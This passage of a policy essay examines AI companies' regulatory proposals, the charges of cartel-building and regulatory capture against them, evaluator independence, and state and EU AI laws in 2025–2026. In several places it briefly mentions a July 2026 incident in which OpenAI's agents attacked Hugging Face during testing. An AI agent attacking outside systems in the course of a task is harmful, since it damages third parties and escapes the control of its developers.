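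5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures for the thresholds.

These principles would not all favour the leading companies. The waiting period would most disadvantage the company that gains most from using AI to build AI, and would give slower competitors time to catch up. The capability thresholds could favour the leaders, because a company with hundreds of safety researchers could show matching improvements sooner than one that reached the same capability with twenty. Regulators might well want to stop the company with twenty, but it would also be the leaders' most serious new competitor.

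Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he argues that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. These positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and liability than a single national rulebook would. However, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Diario TI, an Anthropic draft bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws.

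The blogger thezvi supports much of the outline but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use. He also presses Amodei on whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Fear of losing to a competitor explains why a company won't stop alone, but it isn't a reason to reject a pause that binds everyone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, don't depend on what competitors do.

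On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of common rule, with limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better predictions. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A shared measure would help companies check on each other, and OpenAI published its own figures although it considers them commercially sensitive. But Diario TI notes that the proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role, which leaves it unclear who would punish a breach.

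### Sacks's challenge and the charge of forming a cartel

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" in a post reproduced by Townhall (2026). Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to advise the White House on AI. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is widening. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting evaluators to police competitors that were not even at the frontier. He added that slowing down was in their own interest, because they would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers want models that behave predictably. He wrote that refusing to slow down on their own would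 show that they were after regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a simpler version of the argument. He advised companies not to release a product if they are unsure it is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Following this advice would not have prevented the July incident, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

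Sacks is right that a company with a lead can use some of it for safety, but how much depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a leader could delay by weeks without losing its lead, but not by the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. If two companies share the lead, each is the other's most dangerous competitor, so they would have to slow down together. Sacks seems to accept this when he suggests that the two men could most easily avoid building superintelligence by making a pact with each other. Yet antitrust law may forbid such a pact, and Sacks rejects the waiver that would allow it.

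Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that if AI companies agreed to pace development, courts applying the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, could treat the agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. The firm therefore thinks government involvement is important, possibly including new legislation. Participants would face other risks, including private lawsuits and disputes over trade secrets and their duties to shareholders.

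Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to slow down because they can benefit companies at their customers' expense. Suppose two developers each spend an extra $20 billion a year on training to keep level with each other. An agreement to slow down would save each of them that money even if AI were harmless, while their customers would wait longer for better models. Developers would want the agreement whether or not they were racing towards a catastrophe, so their support for it is poor evidence of danger. The case for allowing it has to rest on preventing harm to people outside the companies. Limits set by a regulator would answer part of the objection, because competitors would no longer choose the pace, though they could still lobby over it. Congress could also restrict an antitrust waiver to safety thresholds and exclude prices and release dates, but a safety threshold can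 also delay a release.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the costs of regulation would strangle new companies. This objection is weaker against the November outline, which exempts smaller companies, than against a rule that covers every developer.

Critics had another reason to suspect the timing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering when Amodei called for a slowdown. A warning that AI may soon be able to seize the internet could attract investors, because it also advertises how powerful AI has become. But investors paying for rapid growth might not have welcomed a chief executive's promise to slow it. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the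 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The essay therefore didn't scare investors away, but the offering's success doesn't show whether the essay helped.

### The independence of embedded evaluators

Sacks also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The claim matters because outside evaluators are supposed to show whether companies keep their promises. METR's funding statement lists donors such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The statement rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

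METR's policy used to be looser. In an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that free access to the companies' models gave METR conflicting incentives.

The remaining ties are indirect. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. METR's statement does not name the organisation, but the list of donors is incomplete. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers another allegation by the Substack author Kevin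 Bass, that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR's work through his foundations. Protos did not check the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

METR's statement therefore rebuts any suggestion that Anthropic pays for its evaluations, but not Sacks's vaguer charge. A donor who holds Anthropic shares might prefer lenient findings, and METR's rules don't exclude such donors.

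METR's access and its published findings are easier to judge than its donors' motives. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees in October had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

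On 5 November, two weeks before the share offering, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The finding embarrassed a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, although investors may have liked it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell which reason explains each redaction.

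Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is more open to criticism. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The American Conservative describes this as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

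### What the companies did on their own

Sacks proposed judging the companies by whether they would slow down before anyone made them, which is a fair test. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and temporarily stopped work on its next Astra model. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. As a rough guide, if a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, each week of delay in its release would cost about $190 million.

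OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it did not fear extinction. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. Sacks's explanation fits these pauses well. They are good evidence that OpenAI took the immediate danger seriously, but weaker evidence of what it believes about more distant dangers.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to attribute to liability, since Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until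 it had better ways to detect misuse.

Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese companies, and about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress on well-specified tasks in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier. At $10 billion a year of extra revenue, a six-week delay in release would cost a little over $1 billion. The six weeks probably set Anthropic back less than a full stop would have, because smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also benefited from spending the time on tighter security, which protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

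Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though the delay may have had little to do with it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that traders also reacted to a passage in which Amodei described replacing outside software with programs that Anthropic wrote with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Anthropic also made the announcement 11 days after the share offering, when it already had the $81 billion.

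Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, at most a quarter of what he wants the law to require. A company might act this way because it expects competitors to exploit any delay, or because it wants credit for restraint without giving up much.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Its signatories, most of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, signed weeks before Amodei's essay, so they weren't simply following his lead. Many employees of AI companies hold shares and would lose money if slower progress lowered the shares' value. Signing anonymously is less risky than signing publicly, but it also brings no public credit, so those who withheld their names were unlikely to be motivated by reputation. The statement is evidence that the worry is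 common among people who build the models, but it does not show that their employers' proposals are the right response.

Anthropic has also moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change spared Anthropic a potentially long and expensive pause but somewhat damaged its reputation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, an April essay, credits the company with admitting the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder. Defenders of the new policy reply that it promotes outside review and describes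 the safeguards the whole industry would need.

Anthropic may have made the change because it sincerely believed that stopping alone achieves nothing. Or it may have made the pledge when a pause seemed unlikely, then found that keeping it might be expensive. Either way, it could drop the pledge because no one outside the company had the power to enforce it. Amodei conceded in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge nine months earlier is one of the clearest examples of why.

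## The argument that companies use their influence to weaken rules

A company can praise regulation in general and still fight every binding rule that legislators propose. Some critics consider this the usual pattern. They worry less about rules that keep competitors out than about corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens rules or stops them from passing. Because general praise costs a company almost nothing and a clause about testing or liability may cost it millions, these critics judge companies by how they respond to specific clauses.

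Wei and colleagues report that many companies publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI but are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any such regulation. A company can therefore express support for regulation while a trade association it helps fund opposes it.

Some opponents of regulation describe the industry similarly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures instead of seeking new barriers against competitors. From the other side, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to present AI rules as needless bureaucracy, and a growing reluctance in the European Union to regulate.

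### How to tell capture from influence

Capture is hard to prove from a weak law that follows lobbying, because the lobbying may not have caused the weakness and the stronger law may have been a bad one. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, acknowledges that generations of research on capture have mostly produced correlations. He argues that anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause it.

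Suppose a draft law gives AI companies three days to report a serious incident, and the final version gives them thirty. An investigator finds an email in which a company's lobbyist asks for thirty. This proves that the company wanted the change and that the law changed accordingly. To show that the public lost something, the investigator would also need evidence that regulators could have used the faster reports, perhaps to warn other companies about the same flaw. To show that the lobbyist caused the change, she would have to rule out other explanations, such as the agency itself asking for thirty days because it had only five people to read the reports.

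Moss and Carpenter reject the old view that powerful companies inevitably capture their regulators, because compelling evidence no longer supports it. Capture comes in degrees, so proving that an industry weakened one clause of a law does not prove that it controls the law.

### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the EU's AI Act became law. They spoke to people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

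| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately or at social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details about their models and publicise favourable examples |
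| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the coverage that officials and voters read |

A former congressional staffer described one form of agenda-setting, in which companies try to turn a political question into a technical one. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better than any outsider.

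Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and laws that bind the businesses that use general-purpose models but not the developers. The second example resembles the case in which Laufer and his co-authors found that regulation can make a product less safe.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One thought that AI developers did not yet have a business worth protecting, but that reason no longer holds after Anthropic's $81 billion share offering. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs, a reason that has become stronger as training costs have risen.

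The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders feared early in 2024. They don't show that the fears came true, and most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. The table of channels may also have prompted interviewees to name channels they would not otherwise have thought of. Between them, the interviewees listed 14 goals for regulation in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which companies also cite when they oppose a rule.

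### Evidence from news reports and public comments

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from an expert-built collection of articles about capture, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The researchers counted 249 instances. The most common category was influence on knowledge and debate, followed by evasion of the law, which included disregard for copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust law.

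Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any instance they could not agree on, so a different team might well reach a total other than 249 instances.

Applying some of the labels also assumes what a critic would need to prove. One mechanism, "playing victim", means complaining publicly that rules are unfair, so a company with a justified complaint would count as engaging in capture. Breaking a copyright law also differs from persuading a government to weaken it, although the result may be the same if a regulator never enforces the law. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The gap probably reflects what journalists can observe more than how often companies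 lobby. The researchers do not claim that the mechanisms caused any policy, and they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Written comments to regulators are easier to study because American agencies usually publish them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They wanted to test the idea of information capture, in which an industry gains control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. They used AI models to find the sources cited in each comment and checked samples by hand.

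Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a possible division of labour between companies and their trade associations.

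The study also counted how often commenters cited their own work. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55% of these citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with about 16% for businesses. These figures contradict one passage in which Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often.

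These results are evidence against one form of capture through one public channel. A count of citations would miss technical claims that a company may base on unpublished tests and make without citing anything. The study also does not measure whether regulators changed anything in response. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If a company's comments contain little because its lobbyists make their case in private meetings, the published record would understate its influence.

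### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act suits the three-part test better because researchers can compare successive drafts with what companies asked for. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. In 2022 legislators considered an amendment that would also have treated generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work.

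OpenAI objected that September in a paper sent to EU officials. TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. The company wrote that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but that people might use it for high-risk purposes. It asked legislators to drop the amendment and rely on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment.

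TIME published the paper a month after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and critics took the contrast as proof of hypocrisy. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because Altman proposed licences only above a certain scale of capability and GPT-3 was an early, much weaker model. Still, the amendment would also have covered GPT-3's successors. A company that wanted strict oversight of powerful models might have suggested a threshold for them, and the proposed labels would not address the dangers Altman described to the Senate.

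OpenAI's paper proves the company's intent, and the law moved in the direction it wanted. It is less clear that OpenAI's lobbying caused the change, because other companies also lobbied on general-purpose AI, and the Parliament replaced the amendment with separate duties for developers of large models, including risk assessments. It is also doubtful that the public interest required the original wording, which would have put a program that writes convincing greeting-card verses in the same category as one that decides who gets a job interview. The case shows successful lobbying against a particular rule, but it does not prove capture.

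*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two requests in Google's 2021 submission on the Act. Google asked legislators to exclude open-source software, which it called critically important to AI innovation. The final Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency duties. Non-profit developers also wanted an open-source exemption, so Google's request may not have been decisive. Google also asked legislators to prioritize techniques that train a model without gathering users' data in one place. It argued that a company using these techniques could not demonstrate compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or give officials direct access to the data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for them.

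The French company Mistral had unusually good access. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have spared it from the Act's requirements. Another pointed out that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the industry. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of large models. The Act that became law in 2024 nevertheless imposes binding duties on these developers, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

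The dispute then moved to the code of practice, which details how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The AI Accountability Lab, citing an article by critics of the drafts, says that successive versions diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that policy be measured against the statute. That test works well here, and makes the public interest easier to identify, because the Act names the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes. By that test, a code that makes those protections optional moves away from the statute.

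It is harder to show that companies caused the change. They took part in the drafting and stood to benefit from fewer duties, but European governments had their own reasons to want a lighter code. The AI Accountability Lab itself reports that German officials discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. A government that loosens rules to attract investment is responding to the industry's power to invest elsewhere, even if no company has asked for looser rules.

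The final code, published in July 2025, still requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk may therefore think the code kept its most important part, while a human rights group may think that the most important part was removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The signatures count against the claim that frontier developers resist every specific rule, though signing was a way to meet duties the Act already imposed.

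Companies can also gain from delay. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Accountability Lab cites reports that the Commission uncritically accepted the industry's call to simplify the Act before it fully applied. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected in 2024 that some companies were deliberately slowing the bodies that write the Act's technical standards. If that were true, it would be a clear case of corrosive capture, because companies could delay the standards and then cite their absence as a reason to postpone the duties. However, a single interviewee's suspicion is weak evidence, and writing standards for a new technology is slow anyway.

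### Promises in place of laws

A voluntary promise can weaken regulation without anyone lobbying against a bill. If companies already test their models and publish the results, legislators may decide that a law is unnecessary. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has no fuel.

Suppose a company expects a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $200 million a year, an expected cost of $100 million. It could make a voluntary promise that costs $40 million a year, a cost that would end if the law passed. If the promise lowers the chance of the law to 20%, the expected cost falls to $72 million ($40 million for the law and $32 million for the promise), so the company gains even if it keeps its word. But a promise can show legislators that a rule is workable. If it raises the chance of the law to 60%, the expected cost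 rises to $136 million. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks seem to have had some of this effect in California, where SB 53 made publishing such frameworks compulsory.

Yew and Judge find a tension in how companies describe their safety tests. In their own policies, companies present the tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when legislators propose rules, the same companies call the science of testing immature. OpenAI described it as "nascent" in 2023. A year later, in response to a California bill, Amodei wrote that its immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

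Companies can reasonably answer that they can rewrite a policy within weeks if a test turns out to be useless, while a legislature may take years to amend a law. But the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development. When Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was "too early" for legislation, he also implied that the time for it would come, and in November 2026 he proposed compulsory tests and a regulator with the power to block a release. This supports the view that he meant what he wrote, though Anthropic had avoided such binding rules in the meantime.

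Yew and Judge catalogue methods but give no data on how often they succeed. They also say they are not arguing that the safety techniques are ineffective. They explain how a safety policy could serve as a defence against regulation, which is relevant to intent, but they don't establish that any government gave up a law because of one. They quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", which made the policy seem to constrain the company little at the time. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release suggests that concern about safety did later constrain its business.

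The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent recent promise. President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor for each company and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no fine but risks embarrassment and the president's anger.

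The accord probably did not replace a strict law, because Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI and was unlikely to sign one anyway. It could still affect Congress or a later president if companies argue that existing promises make legislation unnecessary.

The two best-known signatories have asked for more than the accord contains. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei's November proposals go far beyond an external auditor. Signing the accord is therefore not strong evidence of corrosive capture, since a company that wanted a law and could not get one would have good reason to accept a promise in the meantime. If either company later cites the accord as a reason to reject a binding audit, that will be strong evidence.

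### Expertise and honest opposition

Companies and their defenders reply that legislators need their expertise, because the people who train frontier models know which tests work and which requirements nobody could meet. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies may also want competent officials, because poorly designed regulation is bad for business.

Companies that give legislators useful information usually promote their own interests at the same time. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Ignoring them would have meant losing the helpful information, but a legislator without her own experts would have struggled to separate it from the points that served the company.

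Opposing a bad bill is not capture. For example, a bill might require developers to finish a full safety test within 24 hours of every software update, when the test takes five days. A company might lobby against it and suggest testing before each major release instead. If legislators agree, the company has moved policy in the direction it wanted, but the public loses nothing, because nobody could have obeyed the original rule. The company's response to the amended bill is better evidence of its motives. If it supports a version that answers its objection, the objection was probably sincere, but if it finds a new objection to each version, legislators have reason to think it wants no law at all.

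Critics also need to say in advance what would prove them wrong. If they treat a company's support for a rule as an attempt to shut out competitors, and its opposition as corrosive capture, they can find capture whatever the company does. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that researchers have failed to find an objective way to identify capture, and that people with something to gain can exploit this. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations from within the industry are sincere, because a company may call a rule captured simply because it dislikes it.

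Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by employing their own experts. Wei and colleagues recommend this, along with independent funding for research and better access for civil society groups. Britain has gone further than most countries by setting up the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. But Yew and Judge cite a report that the institute often does not disclose its findings, or whether companies acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Officials may then know enough to question a company's claims, but voters and most legislators still have to trust the officials and the company.

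## What companies and their donors did on actual laws and elections

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Most evidence of how American companies treat binding rules therefore comes from the states, where legislators amended bills in public and companies wrote letters about them. Election spending is also evidence of what the companies and their backers would pay for.

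### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California State Assembly, developers would have needed safety measures before training, including a way to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death or serious damage, a first offence could have cost the developer up to 10% of its spending on computing power to train the model.

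OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to ThePrint. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Some opponents were outside the AI industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) found "substantial problems" even in the amended text, and Nancy Pelosi criticised the bill, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it.

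Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. According to CoinGeek, the original would have let the state sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe. Wiener accepted amendments that August and credited Anthropic with some of them. Legislators also replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. In its letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

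Anthropic thus helped to weaken the bill, but moved towards supporting it after getting only part of what it had asked for. A company that wanted no law at all could have raised new objections instead. OpenAI's main objection was that regulation should be federal, which Wiener could not have resolved by amending a state bill.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 after what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, calls an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This reason can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers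 only the largest models. SB 53's lighter duties more likely explain why he treated the two bills differently, but he could have preferred lighter duties because he was worried about innovation or because he had listened to lobbyists.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not set a particular standard of safety.

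The Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the bill lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the new threshold.

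The analysis lists only trade groups as opponents of the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic is the only frontier developer the analysis lists as a supporter. By then the bill no longer required audits, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that it would have accepted the stricter version.

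OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, OpenAI argued that California should treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards (*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). OpenAI had already signed the European Union's code of practice, so the proposal would have spared it duplicate work, but also left California with little say over what OpenAI had to do. OpenAI also warned about the effect on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

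In one of the amendments, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

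This is a stronger case of capture by Carpenter's test than the European ones. An official document attributes the weaker text to the opposition, and OpenAI has since argued that the law should cover such conduct. However, the earlier wording might not have covered the attack either, because it happened during a test and harmed no one physically. Legislators may also have narrowed the bill mainly to avoid a second veto. Not every amendment harmed the public, since the higher revenue threshold spared smaller companies some paperwork.

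On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when legislators had little time to act on it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, but that the protections might still be needed.

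### New York, Illinois and SB 813

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by State Assemblyman Alex Bores, started with a lower threshold: the version the legislature passed covered AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It required them to publish security protocols, disclose serious incidents to the attorney general, and ensure that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. San Francisco Public Press found that New York's legislators largely kept their stiff fines, while California's legislators yielded on theirs. The act became law in December 2025. The Los Angeles Times describes it as requiring major developers to be open about their safety protocols and to report incidents promptly.

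Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says the bill combines public reports on catastrophic risk and safety incidents with whistleblower protections and penalties for developers that fail in their duties. OpenAI supports both the New York and Illinois laws, which The Next Web considers stronger than California's. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress later makes national. Matching state laws are cheaper to comply with than fifty different ones, so a company could favour this approach for its own convenience as well as for safety.

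California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but it does not oblige any developer to hire one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. California will therefore have approved auditors before it restores the compulsory audits that legislators cut from SB 53.

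OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September 2026, along with a bill on screening orders for synthetic genes and another on children's use of chatbots. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements came too late to help them pass. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not endorsed some of them before, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had lobbied against some.

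### Federal pre-emption

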